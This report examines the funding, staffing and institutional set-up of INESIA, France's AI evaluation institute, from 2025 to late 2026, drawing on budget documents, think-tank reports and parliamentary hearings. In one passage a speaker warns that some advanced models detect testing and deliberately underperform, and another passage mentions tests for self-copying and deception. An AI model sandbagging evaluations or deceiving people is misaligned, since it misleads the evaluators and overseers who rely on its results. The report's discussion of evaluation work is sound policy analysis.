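# INESIA's budget and staff, and the dispute over whether they are enough

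## How INESIA was set up in January 2025

INESIA, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, is France's institute for testing AI systems and studying their risks. The French government announced it on 31 January 2025, ten days before an international AI summit opened in Paris. It groups four existing public bodies: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for computer science; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government team of data scientists that supports the regulation of digital platforms. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works under the Prime Minister, leads the institute.

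INESIA's budget and staff are hard to determine because the government created no new organisation for it. Employees of the four bodies do the work, and the money comes from budgets that also fund many other things. Finding out what France spends on the institute means searching several sets of accounts for amounts that nobody was required to list separately.

### What such an institute does and what it uses up

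The model for INESIA came from abroad. In November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States announced AI safety institutes, and Singapore started a comparable testing programme. According to *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024), by the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, these institutes build tests for the most advanced AI models, including tests for dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, or for a model's ability to copy itself or deceive people. They help companies with red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. They also run evaluations themselves and report the results to their governments, so that a minister can step in quickly if a risk looks unacceptable.

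Most of this work takes specialist staff, and AI companies often want to hire the people who can design a good test of a model's hacking ability. It also takes computing power. One evaluation can involve running a model on thousands of tasks, several times each, and it costs more when the model works on a single task for hours.

Testers also need access to the models, which money alone does not buy. Any tester can pay to use the public version of a model, but examining it before release, or with its safeguards switched off, requires the developer's agreement. Institut Montaigne noted that the foreign institutes had negotiated this kind of privileged access and were sharing information with one another. At the British summit of November 2023, France had signed up to an arrangement under which a few governments could test the largest companies' models before release, but it had no national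 body responsible for the testing.

### What two reports had asked for

Institut Montaigne wanted France to fill that gap in two steps. The government would set up an AI evaluation centre in the first half of 2024, using existing teams. Parliament would later turn it into an independent authority with regulatory powers. The centre would evaluate the largest models, coordinate France's position on technical standards, and help French companies comply with the EU's AI Act at low cost.

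Institut Montaigne said the centre would need 50 to 60 full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one), with at least 10 to help companies and another 40 to 50 to evaluate the safety and cybersecurity of AI. It asked for lasting funding but gave no total cost for the centre. It suggested LNE as a possible host because LNE already had about fifteen people evaluating AI systems, and it thought selling evaluation services might eventually cover part of the centre's costs.

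Institut Montaigne argued that France's existing efforts, including LNE's evaluation team and ANSSI's certification of digital products, lacked coherence, did not cover the testing of large general-purpose models, and did not have the staff or money to do so. It also argued that the eventual authority should stand outside government, because a government that wants its country to stay at the forefront of AI has a motive to play down the risks and underfund the evaluators. It gave ANSSI, which answers directly to the executive, as an example of the less suitable arrangement.

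The think tank also pointed to the nuclear sector, where France at the time had a regulator with a budget of €68 million and a separate technical institute with €288 million. Far more money therefore went to research and evaluation than to regulation. The think tank called the comparison limited, which is reasonable because AI has no equivalent of reactors to inspect, but it suggests that most of the cost of a serious regime would be for research and evaluation.

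The second report had more official standing. It came from the Artificial Intelligence Commission, which Élisabeth Borne, then Prime Minister, had announced in September 2023. Its co-chairs were Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, and the economist Philippe Aghion. According to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, the Commission gave its 25 proposals to the President on 13 March 2024.

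The French Artificial Intelligence Commission, in *AI* (2024), agreed that France needed to be able to test AI systems independently of their suppliers, but it opposed making one body responsible for applying the whole AI Act. It thought such a body, which it compared to a French "AI Safety Office", would make the system less resilient and leave regulators in sectors such as health, finance and data protection without AI skills of their own. It wanted several supervisors, each close to its own market, to share a stronger evaluation capability.

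The Commission's Recommendation 24 called for a public and private "evaluation ecosystem" for France and Europe, at a cost of €15 million over five years, or €3 million a year. Recommendation 23, on organising national AI governance, would cost another €5 million. The whole plan came to €27 billion, so the evaluation item was about 0.06% of it. Neither Recommendation 24 nor the chapter behind it gives a staff number, so it is hard to compare the Commission's request with the figure of 50 to 60 full-time equivalents from two months earlier.

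### The launch

Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025. The economy ministry presented it as France's follow-up to the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, in which a group of governments had set priorities for safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The ministry's announcement said the institute would allow France to "play a full role in the international network of AI Safety Institutes". Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, quotes the announcement in *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025).

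According to InDiplomacy (2025), which relayed the foreign ministry's account, the SGDSN leads INESIA alongside the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), the part of the economy ministry that deals with industrial and digital policy. The institute therefore answers to both a national security service and a service whose work includes helping French companies grow. It sits inside government, a position Institut Montaigne had warned against for its future authority.

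Ten days after the launch, LNE (2025) listed three missions for INESIA in its own statement: to evaluate how reliable and capable AI models are, to make advanced models secure, and to support regulation. The four bodies contribute to these missions in different ways.

- **ANSSI** knows how attackers break into computer systems and how to defend them. It dates from 2009, according to the Assemblée nationale, and is part of the SGDSN, so the institute's leader already had one of its members in-house. For the Paris summit ANSSI published an analysis of the cyber risks that AI systems face. Inria, LNE and PEReN all signed it, along with two other French institutions and 19 foreign partners, which suggests that the four could already work together.
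- **Inria** brings researchers. Many questions about how to test a large model are still research questions, and Inria has since started a programme devoted to them, as LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reported.
- **LNE** brings the most direct experience of the job. LNE counted more than 15 years of work on measuring AI and more than 1,500 evaluations, on systems for language, images and robotics. Most of that record necessarily predates the large general-purpose models that foreign institutes concentrate on.
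- **PEReN** brings data scientists who work for regulators. Its usual subject is the digital platforms and their algorithms, and its natural place in INESIA is the third mission.

The institute also inherited work from a joint exercise that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom had led to improve the testing of models in several languages and on cybersecurity. According to InDiplomacy, France supplied datasets for the cybersecurity part.

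The accounts by Campus France, InDiplomacy and LNE give no budget for INESIA and no number of new or transferred posts. LNE mentions support from France 2030, the State's large investment plan, without giving an amount. The Prime Minister wrote about INESIA in the foreword to *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, the committee of ministers that deals with AI. The foreword presents the creation of INESIA as a way for France to give itself the resources it needs to create trust, but includes no figure. It also describes INESIA as a first in Europe, which is true only if the United Kingdom is left out.

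### What it means to have no legal personality

The announcement said the four bodies would come together "without creating a new legal structure", in the ministry's words as quoted by Campus France. INESIA is therefore more like a joint project with a name and a leader. It has no legal personality, so under French law it cannot own things, sign contracts, employ people or go to court in its own name, as a company or a town can.

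INESIA has no legal personality, so if it needs to rent computing power for tests, another body must sign the contract. Inria and LNE could sign in their own names because they are public establishments with legal personality. ANSSI, PEReN and the SGDSN are services of the State without separate legal personality, so if one of them took on the contract, the State would be the party to it. The body that signs receives the invoice and records the payment in its accounts with the rest of its computing spending.

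An engineer who works full-time on INESIA's evaluations is still employed by LNE, Inria or the State, and counts towards that employer's headcount. If the employer assigns half of an engineer's time to INESIA, its headcount stays the same, and only an internal record would show the change.

When the French State subsidises a public establishment such as Inria, the budget documents name the recipient. INESIA cannot receive a subsidy because it is not a legal person. Parliament can therefore fund everything the institute does without voting on a line that carries its name. The government can still publish a breakdown, but is not required to because of INESIA's legal form.

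There were decent reasons for setting INESIA up this way. An independent authority needs an Act of Parliament, and Institut Montaigne had recommended starting with existing teams for speed. It had also said it wanted a single organisation to bring scattered expertise together, rather than yet another public entity. INESIA resembles the first step it recommended, and its shared expertise fits the Commission's preference for several supervisors over one. But the launch did not visibly include the dedicated staff that Institut Montaigne had included in its proposal. If Institut Montaigne was right in January 2024 that the existing teams lacked the people and money to test large models, putting them under a common name would not by itself have changed that.

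### The budget terms

Programme 129, the State budget line for coordinating government work, is the first place to look for INESIA's funding. It funds the SGDSN, including ANSSI, and other services around the Prime Minister. Inria, LNE and PEReN get their State funding from elsewhere, and France 2030 has its own budget lines.

French budget documents give two amounts for the same activity within a programme: commitment authorisations (*autorisations d'engagement*), which cap what the State may promise to pay, and payment credits (*crédits de paiement*), which cap what it may pay out in a given year. They count staff in full-time equivalents, usually averaged over the year, so someone who starts full-time in July counts as a half.

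In an invented example, the SGDSN signs a three-year computing contract for INESIA in January 2025, worth €900,000 and paid in equal yearly instalments, and takes on two half-time engineers to use it. Programme 129 then needs €900,000 of commitment authorisations in 2025 for the contract, but only €300,000 of payment credits in each of 2025, 2026 and 2027. The engineers add one full-time equivalent. A newspaper could accurately report the contract as €900,000 or as €300,000 a year, but the budget would show only slightly larger totals for the SGDSN. If LNE had signed the contract and hired the engineers out of its own funds, Programme 129's figures would not have changed.

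Even when the State publishes an amount, it may spend much less. France's public audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), examined the second phase of the national AI strategy and found that the State had budgeted €1.1 billion for 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first announced. Most of the schemes started slowly, and by 30 June 2025 the schemes had used 35% of that budget. This means the State had announced roughly €1.6 billion and used less than €400 million, with six months of the period left.

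## Money and staff from 2025 to spring 2026

INESIA's first year and a half fell under two State budgets. The 2025 finance law came into force in mid-February 2025, two weeks after the institute's launch, and the government presented its 2026 budget bill that October. In both, the SGDSN's money sits in "action 2" (coordination of security and defence) of Programme 129. Neither the 2026 plan for action 2 nor the government's itemised account of the action's 2025 spending has a line for INESIA.

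### INESIA in the budget documents

The most detailed source is the French government's *Projet annuel de performances*, which is attached to the 2026 bill. INESIA does not appear among the SGDSN's expenses or in the tables of posts, even though the plan lists very small items. For example, it records the transfer of seven posts and €1.3 million from a research programme to the SGDSN for the High Commissioner for Atomic Energy, and of a single post from the gendarmerie for a project on classified communications. The listed transfers add up to exactly the net 25 posts that Programme 129 gained from the rest of the State budget, and none of them is for INESIA. Staff on loan to INESIA would not appear in the plan if the lender kept paying their salaries.

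The French government's matching report on 2025, the *Rapport annuel de performances*, lists the SGDSN's spending on audits, software, rents, servers and subsidies. It has no entry for INESIA either.

One parliamentary report that does name INESIA is Masset (2025), *Direction de l'action du Gouvernement*, which reviewed the 2026 bill for the Senate's law committee. Masset judged that France's AI policy still fell short of its strategic needs. He counted INESIA among the promising initiatives and noted that the SGDSN was closely involved in creating it, but gave no figures for its funding or posts. His complaint about low investment was mainly about the State's digital directorate, so it applies only indirectly to INESIA's funding.

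Two other reports titled *Direction de l'action du Gouvernement* cover the SGDSN at more length, one by Dalloz (2025) for the National Assembly's finance committee and one by Cadic and Vallet (2025) for the Senate's defence committee. Neither report mentions INESIA in its chapter on the SGDSN.

The Cour des comptes examined a different budget, the €1.1 billion of the national AI strategy for 2023 to 2025. Its summary divides that budget into training and research, generative AI, embedded and low-energy AI, and adoption by companies, with no separate heading for evaluation or safety. Any of this money that paid for AI testing by INESIA's members would be under one of those four headings, most likely training and research.

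### A shortage of pay money in 2025

The SGDSN took on the leadership of INESIA in 2025, a year when it was short of money. Action 2 had €406 million in payment credits, down from €438 million in 2024, and the finance law required the SGDSN to end the year with ten fewer full-time equivalents. Cadic and Vallet reported that the SGDSN told senators in November 2025 it had realised very early in the year that it did not have enough money to pay all its staff through to December.

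The government changed course during the year. It added €5 million for pay, and according to Dalloz it let the SGDSN plan for 20 more full-time equivalents instead of ten fewer. In September it also added €12.4 million in payment credits for ANSSI and three other services:

- Viginum, which detects foreign manipulation of online debate;
- OSIIC, which runs the State's classified communications;
- the GIC, which carries out wiretaps and similar measures for the intelligence services.

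The government justified the extra money by the rapid rise in cyberattacks and disinformation aimed at France. According to the government's report on 2025, ANSSI spent much of it on replacing old servers and network equipment (€6.3 million) and on subsidies to 17 recipients that help local organisations with cybersecurity (€6.4 million). Some of the additional staff may have worked on INESIA, but the government gave other reasons for hiring them.

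### The SGDSN's budget for 2026

In its budget bill for 2026, the government asked for €318 million in payment credits for the SGDSN, €23 million more than in 2025, and for 18 new full-time equivalents.

Dalloz gave a different total for the SGDSN's resources, €431 million, which covers all of action 2, including the GIC and the intelligence services' secret funds. The Sénat's *Mission « Direction de l'action du Gouvernement »* (2025), a summary of Masset's report, gives the SGDSN's increase as €25 million, which also matches action 2 as a whole.

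Of the €23 million, €12.7 million is for pay. The non-pay increase of €10.2 million is the net result of three changes. Defence and security projects shared by several ministries gain €10.4 million, the SGDSN receives €0.3 million for the High Commissioner for Atomic Energy, and it saves €0.5 million on a defence studies institute. INESIA could therefore have received more money for computing or equipment only if the SGDSN took it from something else.

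The full budget can be put together from the lines in the Gouvernement français' performance plan, with the pay figure from Dalloz.

| Use of the SGDSN's payment credits in 2026 | € million |
|---|---|
| Pay | 103.9 |
| Projects shared between ministries | 101.2 |
| Secure government communications | 29.3 |
| Buildings | 28.9 |
| ANSSI's cybersecurity work | 26.0 |
| General running costs | 11.9 |
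| Subsidy to the defence studies institute | 6.7 |
| Crisis planning, counter-terrorism and Viginum's equipment | 5.5 |
| Grants to outside bodies | 4.5 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 317.8 |

The lines add up to the total, so any money the SGDSN spends on INESIA must come from one of them, probably the line for pay or the one for ANSSI. Nearly a third of the budget also leaves the SGDSN, because the government transfers the money for shared projects to other budget lines. The €318 million is therefore a poor guide to what the secretariat could spend on testing AI.

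Cadic and Vallet linked the increase to cybersecurity and protection against foreign digital interference, and attributed it to the return of war to Europe and the change in relations with the United States. Masset gave the same two purposes for the money and the 18 posts. The item closest to AI in the performance plan is the "computing platforms" that ANSSI needs to adapt. INESIA could presumably use such machines, but the government listed them among ANSSI's general technical needs, next to a data centre and protection against electronic eavesdropping, and did not connect them with AI evaluation.

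### If all 18 new posts had gone to INESIA

As a rough upper bound, if the SGDSN had given all 18 posts to INESIA, the institute would have gained 18 full-time equivalents, about a third of the 50 to 60 that Institut Montaigne had asked for in 2024. A contract employee in Programme 129 costs about €85,000 a year on average, according to the French government's performance plan, so the 18 would have cost about €1.5 million a year. That is about half the €3 million a year that the Artificial Intelligence Commission had proposed for its evaluation ecosystem.

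INESIA probably received far fewer than the 18 new posts. Dalloz showed that one of them was for the GIC, and Masset wrote that Viginum would get three more full-time equivalents. That leaves 14 for ANSSI, OSIIC and the rest of the SGDSN. ANSSI's staff was due to rise from 656 full-time equivalents in early 2025 to 668 in 2026, and Cadic and Vallet tied that increase to the agency's new cybersecurity duties. Those 12 cannot simply be subtracted from the 14, because ANSSI may have filled some of them in 2025. INESIA could therefore have received anywhere from none to 14, but the reasons given for the posts make a number near the bottom of that range seem more likely.

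This bound applies only to new posts at the SGDSN. The secretariat could also have moved some of its existing staff to INESIA.

The bound also does not limit how many staff Inria, LNE and PEReN can lend, since staff on loan are still counted as their own employer's. INESIA could in principle have had 50 people in spring 2026 without receiving any of the 18 posts.

### The member bodies' own means

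ANSSI is the only member whose money is in Programme 129, so the SGDSN's accounts don't cover what the other three contribute to the institute. Besides its 668 full-time equivalents, ANSSI had €26.9 million for non-salary spending in 2026, the same as in 2025. (The table's figure is €0.9 million lower, apparently because it leaves out ANSSI's subsidy to a body that helps cybercrime victims, which the government lists under grants.) ANSSI's salaries are part of the SGDSN's €103.9 million.

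These are large numbers for a cybersecurity agency, but they contain very little information about INESIA. The budget is compatible with seven ANSSI employees testing AI models (1% of its staff) or with 33 (5%).

For LNE, at least, there is a staff figure: Institut Montaigne reported in January 2024 that about fifteen people worked on AI evaluation there. That covers all of LNE's AI evaluation, of which INESIA is now one part. LNE's own count of its evaluations averages around 100 a year. A team of that size can only manage 100 a year if most are fairly small, and a thorough study of a frontier model would take much more of its time.

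### The effects of relying on members' budgets

In early 2025, borrowing staff was faster than hiring them. The SGDSN had been told to shrink and was short of money for salaries, so an institute that needed fifty new recruits would have had to wait. LNE's evaluators and ANSSI's security specialists already had contracts, offices and equipment, and could start as soon as their managers gave them time.

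The drawback is that INESIA competes with those managers' other work. ANSSI's duties were growing quickly. Under NIS2, an EU directive that imposes cybersecurity rules on many more organisations, it has to act as a regulator and carry out inspections. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, it will oversee the bodies that check whether digital products are secure. It also has to carry out most of a new national cybersecurity strategy. Cadic and Vallet wrote that it received 4,386 reports of security events in 2024, 15% more than the year before. ANSSI launched its new inspection team in early 2025, and by July the team had five full-time equivalents. The agency probably did not find many more for INESIA, a joint project with no legal deadlines, if that was what it could find for a coming legal obligation.

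At an Assemblée nationale hearing on 30 April 2026, the head of ANSSI described cybersecurity as the agency's core business and warned that attackers no longer spare anyone. If ANSSI needs the same engineer to respond to a serious attack and to work on an AI evaluation at the same time, it will presumably put the attack first.

The two jobs overlap, however. The head of ANSSI also expected AI to speed up the work of attackers, among others, so an engineer who measures how well a model can break into computer systems is helping ANSSI with its own mission. Tests for biological risks, or for a model's ability to deceive its users, contribute much less to that mission. If each member pays for its own contribution, INESIA will probably do more of the work its members already had reasons to do, and less other work.

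Even with more money, ANSSI would have trouble growing fast. Dalloz noted that its Paris tower, which has 482 workstations, had no room for more staff and was leased until the end of 2030. ANSSI also has offices in Rennes, so the lack of space in Paris hinders recruitment but does not block it completely.

Like INESIA's members, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, took on AI work without matching staff. It estimated that it needed 15 more full-time equivalents in 2026, when more of the EU's AI Act was due to apply. The bill gave it none, and Masset proposed adding ten. He could do that because the CNIL has its own budget line and had quantified its needs.

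A service can have this kind of visibility without being a separate legal entity. Viginum, like ANSSI, is a service of the State within the SGDSN, yet Parliament can see its staff numbers and its €2.6 million for equipment. In the debate on the 2025 budget, when Viginum's staff looked set to stay at 53, senators tabled amendments to give it more money. The amendments lapsed with the first version of the 2025 bill, but the government found additional funds during the year and Viginum grew to 60 people. Members of Parliament could not have tabled similar amendments for INESIA on the basis of Programme 129.

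## New funding and commitments from June to December 2026

Between June and December 2026, the French government promised more money for AI, created an AI authority and hosted an international meeting on AI safety. Only one of the new sums, €13.5 million for a research programme at Inria, was clearly meant for AI evaluation. It is not clear that the other announcements gave INESIA any money, posts or computing power, and several of them created more work for the institute or its members.

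### The €655 million for AI

On 16 June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million for AI from France 2030. According to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026), he said the money would support infrastructure, computing capacity, research, companies and industrial sectors. EFE's *Francia invertirá 655 millones de euros adicionales en IA hasta 2030* (2026) reported that the investment runs until 2030.

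Lecornu's list does not include evaluation or security, and according to the headline of franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026), the money is for developing AI. INESIA's members could still get some of it. Inria could presumably apply for research funds, and any member that wants to test large models needs computing capacity. But the institute would depend on a member to apply and sign on its behalf, and would compete with companies that want the same machines to build and sell AI.

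A small share of the €655 million would make a big difference to INESIA. The 50 staff that Institut Montaigne had asked for would cost €4.25 million a year, at €85,000 each, the average cost of a contract employee in Programme 129. Employing them from July 2026 to the end of 2030 would cost about €19 million, or 3% of the total, not including computing. The government could therefore have funded them without noticeably changing the rest of the plan.

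The €655 million may also turn out to be less than it sounds, as happened with the second phase of the national AI strategy.

### More evaluation work for ANSSI

In the same video, Lecornu announced a French-controlled AI assistant for about a million civil servants. The assistant needs a security check before officials put government information into it, and ANSSI is the obvious agency to do it.

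La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported on 25 August that ANSSI was already in heavy demand to assess products and systems that include AI. The agency had issued a call for tenders, intended for a working group called Sepia, for a second opinion on how it planned to carry out future evaluations.

Hiring a contractor makes sense for an agency with a tight headcount limit, because a contract uses money but no posts. It also makes INESIA's resources harder to count, since a better evaluation method would help ANSSI with its own assessments as well as any work it does for INESIA.

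### Inria's research programme on AI evaluation

The €13.5 million programme is the most concrete new funding of the period. Inria announced it on 22 September 2026, and LaLIST relayed the news on 1 October. The programme is meant to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems as they become more complex. It is funded under France 2030, and Inria runs it as the "programme agency" for digital technology, organising national research in that field as well as doing its own.

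LaLIST's notice does not name any partners, give the programme's length or connect it with INESIA. France's general AI research programme, which Inria runs with the research bodies CEA and CNRS, has €73 million over six years, according to the French government's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024). The evaluation programme would have €2.25 million a year if it also lasted six years, or about €3.4 million a year if it lasted four.

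The total is close to the €15 million over five years that the Artificial Intelligence Commission proposed, but it is small for a national research programme. The general AI programme has more than five times as much. Another Inria programme, on reducing the environmental footprint of computing, has €25 million, according to the French government's *France 2030 : lancement d'un programme de recherche pour un numérique écoresponsable* (2026).

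Both the €13.5 million and Lecornu's €655 million come under France 2030, so the first may be part of the second, making up about 2% of it. Inria may equally have obtained the €13.5 million from earlier France 2030 funds, since preparing a research programme usually takes longer than the three months between the two announcements.

It is hard to say how much of this money will help INESIA. Research programmes pay for work such as doctoral theses, new test methods and experiments. INESIA needs all of that, but it also needs people who can test a new model at short notice, within a couple of weeks, before the developer releases it. A doctoral student with a three-year project is not well placed to do that, and some of the money may go to laboratories unconnected to INESIA.

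Still, Inria has good reasons to involve the other members. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview from after the institute's launch, the interviewee said that Inria had already been working on these topics with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI for more than a year. Inria had held separate agreements with each of them for several years, and INESIA would let them follow a common strategy. Inria can therefore share the programme's work with them under these agreements. If it does, €13.5 million is an upper limit on what the programme brings to INESIA, and the actual figure depends on how much of the research the members do together.

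### The 2027 budget bill and ARIANE

The government presented its 2027 budget bill on 1 October. *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (Boero, 2026) found that the bill had no article on AI and did not clearly include the €655 million.

The missing article has limited relevance to INESIA because the articles of a French finance bill mostly deal with taxes, spending ceilings and legal rules. Any new money or posts at the SGDSN would appear in the annex on Programme 129, which for 2026 was detailed enough to show the transfer of a single post.

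More worrying, the €655 million is hard to find. One innocent explanation is that the government moved the money from other France 2030 projects, which would add to AI funding without adding to the overall budget. Another is that it plans to pay most of it after 2027. Either way, members of Parliament would have trouble checking how much of it is for research or computing, let alone for evaluation.

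Parliament could still change the bill's amounts for 2027. The French Constitution gives it 70 days to vote on a finance bill, so the debate was due to run into December.

Boero mentions that the government has created a dedicated authority, ARIANE. It is unclear whether ARIANE will take over any of INESIA's tasks or staff. If ARIANE mainly supervises companies, it could become a customer for INESIA, since supporting regulation is one of INESIA's three missions. If it also tests models, their work would overlap and they would probably try to recruit the same specialists. Institut Montaigne had wanted to avoid this by turning the evaluation centre into the authority, so that the testers and their budget would move together.

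### The defence council of 14 October

On 14 October, President Emmanuel Macron devoted an entire meeting of the defence council to AI (Loupia, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*). The President chairs this council, which brings together senior ministers and the heads of the military and intelligence services. The SGDSN is its secretariat, so the people who lead INESIA were well placed to raise the institute's needs.

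The council's discussions are secret. If it decided to give INESIA more people or computing power, the public might only find out when the decision appeared in a budget document, and perhaps not even then. The meeting is good evidence that AI had become a security priority for the President, but much weaker evidence that INESIA received more money, since a defence council on AI has many other things to discuss, such as weapons, espionage and dependence on foreign suppliers.

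Loupia also pointed out that the law imposing new cybersecurity duties on companies had still not passed. The National Assembly had not yet debated it in plenary session, almost two years after the EU's deadline. The law will give ANSSI most of its new work as a regulator under NIS2. The delay may have left the agency's engineers a little more time for AI in 2026, but they will have less once the law passes, unless the agency grows.

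### The Paris Call of 9 November

On 9 November, Macron brought together around fifty people, including heads of state and government, researchers and the leaders of AI companies. Some attended at the Élysée Palace and others by video. The meeting produced a declaration on the safety of advanced AI models, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

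Nine states and nine companies signed it, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which is the same text under another name. The states include France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, but the Dutch list is probably more reliable because it comes from a signatory. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

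The signatories promised no money, posts or computing power for national institutes. The phrase "adequate resources" appears once in the text, in a passage on how AI companies organise their internal safety work.

They did promise a lot of things that somebody in each country will have to do:

- develop common standards and tests that keep pace with the most advanced models, with a focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on loss of control over AI;
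- publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and build a shared public collection that could include test methods and results;
- share information about serious incidents, and set up rapid alerts;
- offer confidential channels to whistleblowers.

In France, the first two suit INESIA well. The signatories recognised the role of the international network of AI institutes in making evaluation results comparable, and France gave taking part in that network as one of its reasons for creating INESIA. The alerts are closer to ANSSI's existing work on cyberattacks.

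Covering the listed risks would be hard for an institute that relies on borrowed staff. None of the four members specialises in biological or nuclear threats, so INESIA would need to hire experts or draw on those already working elsewhere in the State. To keep pace with new models, it would also have to repeat the tests after each release. A research grant with an end date is a poor way to fund that permanent cost.

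The developers agreed to support testing by "qualified independent evaluators". This might give INESIA easier access to their models before release, which it cannot buy. The support has to be appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets a foreign institute test its models could argue that it is keeping its promise without giving INESIA anything. The promise does not cover Google's or Meta's models.

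Stanciuc reported that CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA), a French AI safety non-profit, thought the declaration was too weak. The signatories did not agree on any shared limits for the risks a model may pose, so even a very worrying INESIA test result would not automatically oblige a developer to do anything under the Call. The lack of limits also weakens the case for spending more on tests, because a finance minister can reasonably ask what the results will change. The usual answer, which has some merit, is that governments can't set sensible limits until they have reliable measurements.

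### INESIA's first publications

INESIA published its first work on 7 December, four weeks after the meeting. The news agency AFP covered it in *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), published by Boursorama. The article presented the institute as part of a French attempt to gain influence in AI safety, given that France is far behind the United States and China in building models.

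By then, INESIA was 22 months old. The delay is consistent with its having few staff of its own, but it could have other causes. Much of what a government tester learns about a model is confidential, either because the developer insists or because the results would help attackers. An institute inside the SGDSN is likely to be more careful about this than a university, and INESIA may have done much work for ministers that it never released.

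INESIA's publications are not a reliable guide to its staff numbers either. The four bodies signed a joint analysis of AI's cyber risks within days of the launch, before INESIA had time to recruit or borrow anyone. To judge the institute's size from its output, an outsider would need to know who employed the authors, how much time they spent on the work and whose computers they used.

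## The criticism of INESIA's scale and the government's replies

CeSIA, the French AI safety non-profit, criticised weak enforcement of the law and badly organised research funding, first before Parliament in April 2026 and then in a white paper that July. It did not call INESIA too small on either occasion, although the white paper's argument about computing power suggests it may be. Senators complained more directly about money, but they were referring to the SGDSN as a whole.

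### CeSIA's evidence to Parliament

On 2 April 2026, Opecst, the parliamentary office that studies science and technology for both chambers, held a public hearing on AI. The speakers included Arthur Grimonpont, who runs CeSIA's advocacy, and Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy director general for science. Alexis Bacot came from the DGE, which leads INESIA with the SGDSN. The transcript, Opecst's *Où va l'IA* (2026), shows that nobody used the hearing to argue about INESIA's budget.

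Grimonpont mentioned INESIA only once, to explain which British body was its equivalent. He warned that some advanced models can tell when someone is testing them and do badly on purpose. He then made three recommendations:

- enforce the EU's existing laws on AI and online platforms strictly;
- make large public investments in AI conditional on the development of safe systems;
- negotiate a binding treaty, inspired by the one on nuclear non-proliferation, against the most dangerous uses and capabilities.

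His main figure was the $650 billion that the four largest American AI companies planned to invest in infrastructure in 2026. He thought Europe should set the world's standards for AI instead of trying to match that spending.

All three recommendations would create work for evaluators. A treaty that bans a capability is hard to enforce unless someone can measure that capability, and a model that hides what it can do takes more time and skill to test. Grimonpont's programme therefore seems to require a strong INESIA or a similar body, but he did not ask for one, or for more money or staff.

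Gerbeau said that the evaluation of AI models was a very open subject and was now INESIA's responsibility. He added that the institute was contributing to an evaluation programme that Inria had just launched, apparently the one for which Inria announced €13.5 million in September. He did not say how much of the money INESIA would use. Bacot talked about companies adopting AI and did not mention the institute.

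The closest thing to a debate about French resources came when Alexandre Sabatou, a member of the National Assembly, asked whether "frugal" AI, which uses less data and computing power, was an excuse for the gap with American investment. Gerbeau denied this. He had already conceded that academic research had far fewer resources than the technology giants, but said that Inria was still recruiting at a very high level, including from abroad. He also said that an Inria team had matched the accuracy of Google's and Huawei's weather models with far fewer resources.

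This answer is decent for research but works less well for evaluation. A clever research team can often build a smaller model that does the same job, but an evaluator has to test the model the company released, however large it is. Gerbeau's point about recruitment applies better to evaluation, since a shortage of specialists would limit INESIA even if it had plenty of money.

### The white paper of July 2026

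CeSIA also contributed to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). The two organisations ran the project together, consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, and signed a joint foreword.

Their comment on INESIA was narrow. They noted that it had a clear remit and that its February 2026 roadmap listed offensive cybersecurity among the risks it would study. The roadmap also committed the institute to developing ways to evaluate and certify the security of AI systems. But France had not specified how INESIA would give grants to outside researchers.

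More generally, the two organisations thought the problem was "not so much a shortage of money as an architecture of allocation". Funders tend to pay for AI safety or for cybersecurity, so work that combines the two is hard to fund. Most funders also open calls for proposals once a year and review them in several stages, while AI models change every few months. The two organisations wanted funders and researchers to agree on shared priorities and find faster ways to fund the work. They did not propose a target budget for national institutes.

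The French government could cite this in its defence. If the problem is that AI researchers and security specialists work separately, an institute that brings Inria and ANSSI together is part of the solution, even without new money.

According to the white paper, about $1 of philanthropic money goes to safety and security research for every $400 the world invests in advancing AI. This ratio leaves out public spending, so it doesn't show whether France spends enough, even though it sounds like an accusation of underfunding. It is also very rough. The notes put the philanthropic money at around $200 million a year and investment in AI at hundreds of billions, which would make the ratio at least a thousand to one.

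INESIA's lack of grants for outside research is not unusual either. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the institutes in Germany, Japan and the United States do not fund outside research, while those in the United Kingdom and Canada do. CeSIA may also have an interest in INESIA offering grants, because it already evaluates manipulation risks for the European Commission and could presumably apply for them.

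In the same month, CeSIA joined six other European organisations and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in an open letter to the President of the European Commission. According to CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*, they wanted the EU to apply its AI rules diligently. Applying those rules depends much more on EU institutions than on INESIA.

The French government's best-known statements about the institute are the launch announcement and the Prime Minister's foreword to the 2025 AI plan. Both came out more than a year before the white paper, so they can't be replies to these criticisms.

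### Complaints about the SGDSN's budget

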